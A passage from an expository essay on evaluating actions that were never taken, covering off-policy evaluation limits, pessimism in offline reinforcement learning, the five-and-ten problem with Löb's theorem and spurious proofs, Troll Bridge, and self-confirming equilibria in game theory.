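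Their example can be pictured as a choice between a safe option and a gamble. The gamble leads to one of a very large number of rooms. Only some of the rooms are open, and the gamble always leads to an open one. From an open room, the next step wins a prize with some probability and otherwise gives nothing. From a closed room, which no policy can enter, the next step leads either to nothing or to a third outcome whose reward nobody has recorded. The records consist of single steps, half of them from rooms picked at random, and do not label the rooms as open or closed. Two different worlds then produce the same overall totals:

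| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are open | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize from an open room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third outcome from a closed room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of recorded room steps that win the prize | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that lead to the third outcome | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share that lead to nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gamble is worth twice as much in world B, but the analyst can't tell from the totals which world it is. That would take several records of the same room, which are rare when there are many rooms. Foster and colleagues call the problem over-coverage, because the records from unreachable rooms cause it. If all the recorded rooms were reachable, the analyst could count how often they led to the prize.

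The proven requirement grows only with the cube root of the number of situations, and the constant is small. For a billion situations, the proof rules out success only with about 50 records or fewer. But a situation described by an image or a page of text can take far more than a billion forms, and the requirement has no upper limit. A second theorem covers records that real policies could have produced, which include no unreachable situations. The number of records must then grow either with the number of situations or exponentially in other quantities, such as the length of the sequence. Foster and colleagues left open whether recording whole trajectories, instead of separate steps, would avoid the barrier.

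### Factors missing from the records

The results so far assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and its outcome. If the records omit such an influence, an estimate can be wrong even with full overlap and unlimited data. In the imaginary clinic where physicians chose treatments by age, leaving age out of the records made the better treatment look useless. An analyst with only those records cannot tell that age is missing.

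Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, do this for sequences of decisions. Let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability, according to the records, that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. Let $U(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the target policy would really face. The analyst chooses a number $\Lambda \ge 1$ and assumes that

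$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{U(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s,a)} \le \Lambda.$$

With $\Lambda = 1$ there is no hidden confounding, and as $\Lambda$ grows the assumption allows almost anything. The same formula covers an environment that has changed since the records were made. The method then finds the worst value the policy could have under the assumption. For one step, this is

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\,(\text{average result}) + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\Bigr)(\text{average of the worst } \tfrac{1}{\Lambda+1} \text{ of results}).$$

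If an action did harm in 2% of recorded cases and $\Lambda$ is 2, the worst third of cases has an average harm rate of 6%. The formula then gives 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 4%, double the recorded rate. The effects accumulate over a sequence of decisions, because each unfavorable step can lead to a worse situation for the next decision.

Bennett and colleagues tried this on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that other researchers had built from intensive-care records. They deliberately undertrained a policy to represent a risky new candidate, then evaluated it using records from a better-trained policy. Values run from 0 to 1, where a death scores 0, a recovery scores 1 and each step of continuing treatment scores 0.5.

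| $\Lambda$ | Estimated worst-case value | Spread over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | ±0.008 |
| 2 | 0.515 | ±0.036 |
| 4 | 0.338 | ±0.086 |

At $\Lambda = 1$, running the policy in the simulator gave a true value of 0.532 ± 0.002, so the estimate was almost exactly right. The other two rows have no true value to compare with. The drop at $\Lambda = 2$ is smaller than the spread between runs. At $\Lambda = 4$, the worst case implies that a very large share of patients die, and Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether deviations that large are realistic. A hospital would have to determine whether they are before using the result, and it cannot do so from the records, just as it could not determine $L$ from them.

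Sometimes no finite $\Lambda$ is large enough. In the imaginary clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovered, but 40% of patients would recover if everyone got it. Zero multiplied by any number is zero, so the true recovery rate lies outside the range for every finite $\Lambda$.

The method also assumes that the hidden factor takes a fresh value at every step, but a patient's unrecorded frailty would affect every decision during their stay. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work that found such lasting factors can change a policy's value by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

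### Pessimism

An algorithm that searches for the best policy also tends to pick actions that look better in the data than they are. Suppose one action did harm in 2% of 10,000 trials, while each of twenty alternatives does harm 10% of the time but has been tried only ten times. The chance that at least one of the twenty shows no harm in its ten trials is 99.98%, so an algorithm that picks the lowest recorded harm rate will almost certainly choose an action five times as dangerous as the well-tested one.

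The main practical response is pessimism, which means scoring an action by a low estimate of its value, or a high estimate of its harm, when there is little data on it. After ten harmless trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on an action's harm rate is about 26%. The bound for the well-tested action is about 2.2%, so a pessimistic algorithm chooses that action.

With long sequences, exact bounds are rarely available, and algorithms subtract a penalty instead. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe two versions. A widely used method called Conservative Q-Learning lowers the estimated value of actions that the records do not contain. Their own method lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar situations. At each update, it subtracts

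$$\alpha\left(\frac{d(s)}{d_u(s)} - 1\right)$$

from the value of situation $s$. Here $d_u(s)$ is how common the situation is in the records, $d(s)$ is how common it is among the situations the analyst wants to guard against overrating, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A situation that is three times as common under $d$ as in the records loses $2\alpha$, while one that is half as common gains $\alpha/2$.

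Chen and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimates are on average no higher than the true values. But the proof requires every situation under $d$ to appear in the records at least occasionally, since the penalty would otherwise divide by zero. So the guarantee doesn't extend to situations missing from the records. For those, the practical algorithm uses a learned model to predict which situations lie one step outside the data, and penalizes them. How well this works depends on the model.

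Even when pessimism works as intended, it can rule out a harmless action. If one of the twenty alternatives were harmless, its ten clean trials would still give it a bound of 26%. Bringing that bound below 2.2% would take more than 130 trials without harm, but the algorithm never chooses the action, so those trials never happen. The action keeps its low score, which reflects only a lack of data. Agents that learn as they go can have the same problem when nothing corrects their low estimates. Chen and colleagues say that Conservative Q-Learning is often too pessimistic in practice.

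Pessimism also favors familiar actions, which is safe only if those actions are safe. If every recorded treatment for a condition was poor, a pessimistic algorithm will recommend the best of them. Someone would have to decide to test an alternative, for instance in a controlled trial.

### Restricting or regrouping the decisions

The company could instead answer an easier question by keeping the rule about recent files and evaluating a version that changes only what happens to the others. All of that version's actions are supported, so the records are enough to estimate its harm rate. The estimate is useful if the company deploys this restricted version, but it should not be used to justify deploying the unrestricted one.

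Analysts can also regain overlap by describing the situation less precisely. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) does this by using a description from an earlier time. Suppose two files looked alike two months ago. Since then someone has opened one, so the program had to archive it, and the program deleted the other. The program deletes some of the files that looked like these two months ago, so the importance weights based on that earlier description are finite. An outcome model that uses the present situation supplies the rest of the estimate.

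For this to work, the outcome model's error must depend only on the earlier situation and the action, not on what has happened since. In the example, the model's estimate of the danger of deletion would have to be off by the same amount for both files, even though someone has just opened one of them. The records contain no deletions of recently opened files, so nobody can check this for the files that matter most.

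Tamano simulated records in which a growing share of cases lacked overlap. The errors of standard estimators rose sharply, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less and less often. The new method's estimates stayed close to the true value until the share became very large. But the main simulations left out interactions between past and present that would violate the assumption. On real intensive-care records, the new method and the standard ones all estimated a value of about 0.95, but the true value was unknown, so their accuracy could not be checked.

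The same idea applies to the actions of a system that writes text. Two replies are almost never identical, so a new system's exact sentences will hardly ever appear in the old system's records. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) groups texts into a small number of types, called codes. Its method, PolicyLift, estimates which code gives the best outcome in each situation, considering only codes that the old system uses there with probability at least $\tau$. To produce a reply, it samples from the old system until it gets a text with the chosen code.

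The last step makes the evaluation valid. Texts with the same code can differ in quality, but the new policy draws them in the same proportions as the old one did, so the average outcome for that code still applies. A different generator could produce texts that the old system never would, and the records would not determine their value. Schweisthal and colleagues note that the resulting policy could even be worse than the old one. On a benchmark that uses simulated user responses to personalized text, PolicyLift raised the average score from 0.1031 to 0.2363.

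PolicyLift can therefore send messages that nobody has seen before, but only ones that the old system could have written. It can also make rare messages more common. A code that the old system used with probability $\tau$ becomes at most $1/\tau$ times as frequent, and so does each text within it. If $\tau$ is 5%, a harmful reply that the old system gave once in 10,000 replies could appear as often as once in 500. The average score could still improve, because the method chooses codes by their average outcome. A developer worried about one particular harm would need to measure it separately for each code, and the records might contain only a few cases of a harm that rare.

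## How an agent can prove false things about its own unchosen actions

In all of these methods, an analyst outside the policy examines its records. An agent that can predict its own choice is in a different position, as in the earlier example of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, which decision theorists call the five-and-ten problem.

### The agent and its search

*Embedded Agency* sets the problem up as two short programs. The world is a program $U$ that pays 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent is a program $A$ that has the source code of both programs. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

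$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = x)\ \text{ and }\ (A = 10 \rightarrow U = y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. If it finds none, it takes the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the design looks sensible because the ten pays more.

### "If" in logic

The arrow stands for material implication. "$P \rightarrow Q$" is false only when $P$ is true and $Q$ is false, so it is true whenever $P$ is false. Read this way, "If 7 is even, then the moon is made of cheese" is true because 7 is not even.

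Let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Whether it is true depends on what the agent does:

| The agent | "If I take the five, I get 5" | "If I take the ten, I get 0" | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the five | True | True, because it does not take the ten | True |
| takes the ten | True, because it does not take the five | False, because it gets 10 | False |

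So $S$ is true exactly when the agent takes the five. An agent that proves $S$ and takes the five has made no logical mistake. $S$ is false only in the ordinary sense, as a claim about what the agent would have received if it had taken the ten.

### Löb's theorem

The agent's proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program outputs and what PA itself can prove. The notation $\Box\varphi$ means "PA has a proof of $\varphi$".

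One might expect PA to prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every sentence $\varphi$, since this only says that PA's proofs are reliable. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA can do this only for sentences that it can prove anyway:

$$\text{if PA proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then PA proves } \varphi.$$

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself: "if PA can prove this sentence, then $\varphi$".

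1. Suppose PA can prove $\psi$. Checking a proof is mechanical, so PA can also prove that it has a proof of $\psi$. Combining the two gives a proof of $\varphi$.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is provable".
3. By assumption, PA also proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". Together with step 2, this gives "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$".
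4. But that is $\psi$. PA has now proved $\psi$, and by step 1 it can prove $\varphi$.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let $\varphi$ be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. So PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

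### The proof that makes itself true

Löb's theorem now gives the wrong choice in a few steps.

1. Suppose PA has a proof of $S$ and the agent's search finds it.
2. In $S$, the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0, so the agent takes the five.
3. $S$ is true whenever the agent takes the five. So if $S$ is provable, it is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 follow from the source code of the two programs, so PA can prove $\Box S \rightarrow S$.
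5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $S$.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

A similar argument does not lead this agent to the ten, because it takes the ten only when its search for a proof fails. *Embedded Agency* concedes that this asymmetry is a slight cheat, and considers an agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on whatever payoffs it finds. That agent takes the ten, because the non-spurious proof is very short.

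But the genuine proof isn't always shorter than the spurious one. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post by Vladimir Slepnev, adds a long computation to the part of the world program that pays 10. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have committed to in advance.) The genuine proof has to work through that computation. The spurious proof can skip it, because an agent that takes the 5 never triggers it. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0, an agent could even make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

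Slepnev's main example is an agent that receives a proof from elsewhere, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a valid proof that the five is the better choice, so checking the proof for errors doesn't protect the agent.

Step 1 does not distinguish between a proof existing and the agent finding it in the time available. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. So the difficulty does not depend on unlimited computing power, and a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof.

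### Uncertainty about one's own action

No machine can be certain that its hardware will do what its program specifies. If the agent is always somewhat uncertain about its own action, calculating the expected payoff of taking the ten no longer requires dividing by zero. *Embedded Agency* argues that this often fails to help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole argument on the assumption that it does.

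An expected payoff can also be defined but unreasonable. Suppose a robot is 99.9% sure that it will take the five, and believes it will take the ten only if its hardware fails. In nine out of ten of those failures, it also drops the money. Its expected payoff from taking the ten is then 0.1 × 10, or 1 dollar, so it takes the five. The robot is right that a robot taking the ten has probably malfunctioned, but it can't infer from this what it would get if it took the ten while working normally.

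A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the online version of the same discussion, proposed that the agent take each action with at least a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. If it believed the spurious claim $S$, it would take the five with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and expect $5 - 5\varepsilon$. It would actually average $5 + 5\varepsilon$, because it would occasionally take the ten and get 10. Believing $S$ would therefore no longer make it true, and the Löb argument would fail.

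Garrabrant replied that such an agent does more than admit uncertainty, because it sometimes actually takes the ten. This is exploration, which has its own problems. He also described a case in which an agent and its exact copy face the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. A proof that the copy takes the five makes the ten look worthless, so the original problem returns, and a safeguard against proofs about the agent's own action does not prevent it. The commenter answered that if the agent and its copy each had their own source of randomness, neither could prove that their choices would match.

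### Taking whatever one can prove one will not take

The spurious proof works because an agent that can prove it won't take the ten has no reason to take it. To reverse this, Vladimir Nesov proposed that the agent first look for a proof that it will not take some action, and immediately take that action if it finds one. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built this rule into an agent and called it "playing chicken with the universe". The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any sentence has a proof.

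In the example with the two bills, suppose PA proved "if I take the ten, I get 0". PA can also prove "if I take the ten, I get 10" from the code of $U$. Both can hold only if the agent does not take the ten, so PA would prove that it doesn't. The rule would then make the agent take the ten, and PA would have proved something false. So if everything PA proves is true, PA never proves the spurious sentence. The agent finds the real payoffs and takes the ten without acting on the rule.

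In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) objects that an agent using this solution seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. For agents that reason with probabilities, the obvious equivalent is to take any action with probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitely small value.

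### Fixing the order of the search

Benson-Tilsen studied whether a well-chosen search order could replace the rule. The agent in this model also has a halting oracle. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove.

Suppose the agent tries a payoff of 5 first for the five and a payoff of 0 first for the ten. If PA could prove that the agent won't take the ten, it could also prove "if I take the ten, I get 0", because the first half would be false. The agent would then record 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, and take the five. So if PA could prove that the agent won't take the ten, the agent wouldn't take it. By Löb's theorem, that proof exists, and the agent takes the five.

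Now suppose the agent tries the value 10 first when it evaluates taking the ten. A proof that it won't take the ten would make it record 10 for that action and take it, so the Löb argument fails and the agent takes the ten.

Benson-Tilsen proved that the only search orders that guarantee the best choice, whatever the true payoffs are, are those in which the agent tries the best possible payoff first for every action. Using such an order is another way of adopting Nesov's rule of playing chicken, because any action that the agent provably won't take then looks as attractive as possible. The theorem applies to agents of this simple type, in worlds where each action's true payoff is provable.

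### Provability logic

The symbol $\Box$ follows a small set of rules known as provability logic. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proposed this logic as a framework for questions like "what would they do if I did this?" They studied programs that read each other's source code and then choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

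One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Let $C$ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If $C$ is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so $\Box C \rightarrow C$. By Löb's theorem, $C$ is provable, so the two copies cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that PA proves nothing false. The kind of self-fulfilling proof that cost the other agent five dollars makes cooperation possible here.

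*From halting oracles to modal logic* applies the same method to a choice between payoffs of 10 and 5. The agent takes the ten if it can prove that doing so pays 10, and otherwise takes the five. Let $T$ be "the agent takes the ten". The world pays 10 exactly when $T$ is true, so "if I take the ten, I get 10" is equivalent to $T \rightarrow T$. The agent's behavior is then

$$T \leftrightarrow \Box(T \rightarrow T).$$

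The agent takes the ten because $T \rightarrow T$ is trivially provable. The method turns a question about an unlimited proof search into a formula that a computer can solve. However, this agent succeeds because it looks for the best payoff first, as Benson-Tilsen's theorem would suggest. Provability logic makes such agents easier to analyze, but their "if", the arrow inside the box, is still material implication.

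### Ranking by proof length

Another idea is to separate real consequences from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. Garrabrant conjectured that if "$P \rightarrow Q$" has a much shorter proof than "$P \rightarrow$ not $Q$", then $Q$ is a real consequence of $P$.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent choosing between a safe option that gives 5 and a risky option that gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes the risky option if PA proves "risky $\rightarrow$ 10", and otherwise takes the safe one.

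PA is consistent as far as anyone knows, so intuitively the risky option would pay 10. But PA cannot prove "risky $\rightarrow$ 10", so the agent takes the safe option. If PA could prove it, the agent would take the risky option and PA could verify this. PA would then prove that the payoff is 10 and therefore prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do.

PA can, however, prove "risky $\rightarrow$ 0". In slightly simplified form, the argument is:

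1. Suppose the agent takes the risky option. According to its code, PA must have proved "risky $\rightarrow$ 10".
2. PA can also verify that the agent takes the risky option. So PA proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
3. Only an inconsistent PA can prove its own consistency. So PA is inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

There is no proof of the opposite claim, "risky $\rightarrow$ not 0". PA cannot prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including the sentence that makes the agent take the risky option. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken the risky option, it would have got nothing and arithmetic would have been inconsistent, but a program's choice cannot make arithmetic inconsistent.

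The example also works when both claims have proofs. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length $n$, any proof of "risky $\rightarrow$ 10" must be longer than $n$, while the length of the spurious proof grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

The mistake seems to be in step 1, which reasons backward from the action to the proof search that caused it. Pearl's methods cut the links between an action and its causes before evaluating an intervention on it. The conclusion drawn from the counterexample is that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of cutting these links.

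A second version of the conjecture, in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, also had a counterexample. *Counterfactual Induction* later used a generalized form of probability to define proof-length counterfactuals precisely, so that questions about impossible worlds have definite answers. But precision alone does not address the counterexample, because the conjecture's answer there was already clear and seems wrong.

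### Varying the algorithm

In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent treats its decision procedure as a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. With the two bills, the agent supposes that the function outputs "ten", finds that it would receive 10, and takes the ten. Exact copies of the agent run the same function, so the agent supposes that their outputs change too. Two identical programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore compare both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperate.

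The usual objection is that the theory does not explain how to work out what follows from a different output. If the function outputs "five", then "this function outputs ten" is a mathematical impossibility, like "7 is even". In ordinary logic, anything follows from an impossibility, so the theory also needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would explain which facts would change and which would stay the same.

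The risky option gives a payoff of 10 if we suppose, as seems natural, that the agent takes it while PA stays consistent. Because the agent's output depends on what PA can prove, the theory needs a justification for changing the output while leaving PA alone.

Programs that are similar but not identical raise the same question. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over its exact copies and much less over programs that only resemble it. But it leaves unresolved how this would work, and lists logical counterfactuals among the major open problems in decision theory.

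### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem presents the choice between the safe and risky options as a story. An agent wants to cross a river, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing is worth 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not, and not crossing is worth 0. An agent that acts only on proofs can prove, by much the same argument as before, that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't cross.

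This might be due to the agent's inability to weigh risks, so consider an agent that uses probabilities. It is certain of anything PA proves. It also follows a version of Nesov's rule by taking any action to which it assigns probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of Nesov's rule. Let $B$ be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

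1. Suppose $B$ is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent was certain that crossing would pay −10, so it did not cross for the payoff. It must have crossed because of Nesov's rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. So if $B$ is provable, $B$ is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, $B$ is provable. The agent is certain that crossing would be a disaster, and it stays off.

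An agent that gave the explosion a 1% chance would expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 points from crossing. But this agent never considers probabilities, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point. Nesov's rule, which was supposed to prevent self-fulfilling proofs, helps to produce one here.

Probabilities do help with some other problems that Löb's theorem causes. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this question required agents to prove that their actions met certain criteria, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle to this. It does not block probabilistic agents in the same way. In Troll Bridge, however, the probabilistic agent is still vulnerable because it fully accepts any proof it finds.

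Some people think the agent in Troll Bridge reasons correctly. If an agent that acts only on proofs crosses the bridge, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. In doing so, it has in effect proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Crossing would therefore be a sign that the agent's logic was broken, so staying off the bridge is sensible.

The opposing view is that an agent should work out what an action leads to before deciding whether taking it would be crazy. A chess player considering a queen sacrifice has to look at the resulting position. A player who thinks "I would only do that if I had lost my mind, and then I would play the rest of the game badly" will reject the move without examining it. Defenders of the agent answer that chess has no troll that punishes bad reasoning.

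The defense is fairly convincing for the agent that acts only on proofs, since it has no proof that the bridge is safe. It is much weaker for the probabilistic agent, which could reasonably worry about its own consistency but is certain that the bridge would explode. The argument that the bridge would explode works only because the agent would accept it.

### Two kinds of "if"

On a more deflationary view, the five-and-ten problem arises only from using material implication to express what would happen if the agent took an action. Material implication makes every "if" statement about an unchosen action true, so it was never a good way to compare actions. On this view, most other ways of formalizing a choice would avoid the problem, and avoiding it is not much of an achievement.

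In the two-bill problem, the agent can simply imagine replacing itself with a program that always takes the ten, and evaluate that action by proving what payoff the program would get. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives the right payoffs when the outcome depends only on the action taken. The proofs are about fixed programs, not the agent's own decision, so the problem from Löb's theorem does not arise.

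*Embedded Agency* already gives part of this answer. The correct choice looks obvious from outside because whoever wrote the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world has to find that division itself, and the world may contain other programs that resemble or predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because people easily take the ten, yet it is hard to write down a formal procedure that does the same. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will fail to take it.

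Replacing the agent goes wrong against PrudentBot, another of Barasz and colleagues' programs. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other. Suppose an agent facing PrudentBot evaluates each option by imagining a program in its place that always takes that option. PrudentBot would defect against a program that always defects, and also against one that always cooperates, because the latter cooperates even with defectors. The agent concludes that PrudentBot will defect whatever the agent does, so it defects too, and both end up worse off than two PrudentBots would have been.

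## Why wrong beliefs about untried actions can last

An agent can be permanently wrong about an action if its mistaken belief stops it from trying the action and finding out. The belief doesn't have to come from a spurious proof. Game theorists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s, starting with threats that nobody ever has to carry out.

### A threat that deters entry

*Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes a firm whose monopoly is worth 300. A rival can pay 10 to enter the market. The incumbent can then share the market, which gives each firm revenue of 50, or start a price war that leaves both with no revenue. The table lists the rival's payoff first.

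| | Incumbent shares | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Rival enters | 40, 50 | −10, 0 |
| Rival stays out | 0, 300 | 0, 300 |

If the rival expects a price war, it stays out, and nobody sees what the incumbent would have done. But if the rival entered, fighting would cost the incumbent 50, so the threat of a price war is hard to believe.

It is still a Nash equilibrium for the rival to stay out and the incumbent to plan to fight, which means that neither firm could do better by changing only its own strategy. The rival would lose 10 by entering. The incumbent gains nothing by dropping its plan, because it never has to fight while the rival stays out. A situation is off-path if it never arises when everyone follows their strategy. A player's plan for an off-path situation doesn't affect that player's payoff, so Nash equilibrium doesn't require the plan to be sensible.

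Reinhard Selten first required the strategies to be an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a game by itself, whether or not play reaches it. This rules out the threat, because the incumbent does best by sharing after entry. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten found that some difficulties with unreached parts remained, and proposed a stricter test.

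The stricter test supposes that every player makes mistakes with some small probability. If the rival enters by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, a plan to share earns the incumbent $50\varepsilon$ more than a plan to fight. The two plans earn the same only if mistakes are impossible, so even very rare mistakes make the threat to fight the worse plan.

Sometimes a player also has to guess how play reached an off-path point. Suppose the incumbent can see that a rival has entered but not whether it built a small or a large plant, and fighting makes sense only against a small one. If rivals never enter, the probability that an entrant has a small plant is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero.

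Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require players to have beliefs even at such points, and every decision to be part of the best strategy for the rest of the game. The beliefs must be the limit of what probability theory gives as mistakes become rarer and rarer. If the rival enters with a small plant with probability $\varepsilon$ and with a large one with probability $\varepsilon^2$, the incumbent's belief that the plant is small is

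$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

which approaches certainty as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If the two probabilities are swapped, the incumbent becomes certain that the plant is large. The definition permits both beliefs, although they call for opposite responses. It makes the incumbent's beliefs fit some pattern of rare mistakes, but no record of play shows which pattern is right. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, also showed that some of the permitted beliefs do not fit any single theory of what the other players are doing, contrary to a claim by Kreps and Wilson.

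### Self-confirming equilibrium

These refinements concern what a player should believe off the path of play. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, study which beliefs experience would correct. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens on the path. Their other beliefs can be wrong because players never observe anything that contradicts them.

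In the entry game, suppose the incumbent would share the market, but the rival wrongly expects a price war and stays out. This outcome is self-confirming, since the rival never learns that it was wrong. But it is not a Nash equilibrium, because the rival could gain 40 by entering.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example in which a policymaker has plenty of data. Two countries attract a foreign investor by granting it monopolies. Each unit of investment produces a total benefit of 3 under a monopoly and 4 under competition, but the investor's share is larger under a monopoly. Normally, both countries grant monopolies and get one unit each. Occasionally, one government refuses, and both units go to the other country.

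An international agency that studies these records will find that countries without monopolies get no investment, so it will recommend monopolies for both. If both governments refused to grant a monopoly, the investor would still invest, and each country would produce a benefit of 4 instead of 3. This outcome isn't in the records because the two governments never refuse at the same time.

A mistake in the opposite direction is easier to discover. In another of their examples, a farmer can eat some seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler takes the whole harvest in wartime, which is half the time, and 1 otherwise. The farmer plants, expecting to keep 1.5 on average. In the records, the high tax brings in 4 and the low tax 1, so an adviser recommends the high tax every year. The farmer then eats the seed, and revenue falls to zero.

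Economists call this kind of error the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. It can be harmful when it leads people to adopt a bad policy, but the results then provide evidence against that policy. Wrongly rejecting a good policy produces no evidence, so the wrong beliefs that last are mostly ones that make untried actions look worse than they are.

### How much patient people would find out

People who care about the future have a reason to experiment, since they can use what they learn for years. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005), Fudenberg and Levine ask which false beliefs would survive such experimentation. Their example comes from the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person could jump into the river. If the accused drowned, their house went to the accuser. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law seems to be based on a belief that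 guilty people are more likely to drown. Teaching everyone that lightning strikes criminals would have been simpler, since it would require no accusers.

In their model, the belief that lightning strikes criminals doesn't last. Patient young people commit a few crimes to experiment, find that they are struck no more often than anyone else, and keep committing crimes. Under the river law, they learn from the same experiment that crime leaves them worse off, because accusers name the right person and the guilty often drown.

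The accusers' false belief that lasts is that a falsely accused person would survive the river and the accuser would then die. Accusers could test this only after a crime, and crimes are rare, so what they learned would seldom be useful and would not be worth the risk. An error that takes two unusual actions in a row to expose therefore lasts longer than an error about what follows one unusual action. The model is deliberately simple, and Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that real people may also experiment for reasons it leaves out.

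Players can sometimes correct a belief without experimenting. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that self-confirming equilibrium doesn't account for what players may know about each other's payoffs. An agency that knew the investor's payoffs could work out that the investor would still invest if neither country offered a monopoly. But this kind of reasoning relies on the other player acting rationally in a situation that has never come up.

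### Rationality at a point that rational players never reach

Backward induction is the standard way to do this reasoning. It finds the best choice at the last move of a game, then at the move before, and so on back to the start. At a round table in 1998, Robert Aumann and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker stated opposite theorems about it. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* recounts that Aumann's theorem was that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction result, while Stalnaker's was that it does not. Common knowledge of rationality means that everyone knows the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

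*Epistemic Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2012) illustrates the dispute with a short game. Ann moves, then Bob, then Ann again, and each can stop the game or continue.

| What happens | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 2 |
| Bob stops | 1 |
| Ann stops at her last move | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 |

By backward induction, nobody stops. But suppose Ann plans to stop immediately, although she would continue at her last move if play got there. Bob plans to stop if he gets a turn. Each knows the other's plan. Ann's plan makes sense because stopping gives her 2, and continuing would give her only 1, because Bob would then stop.

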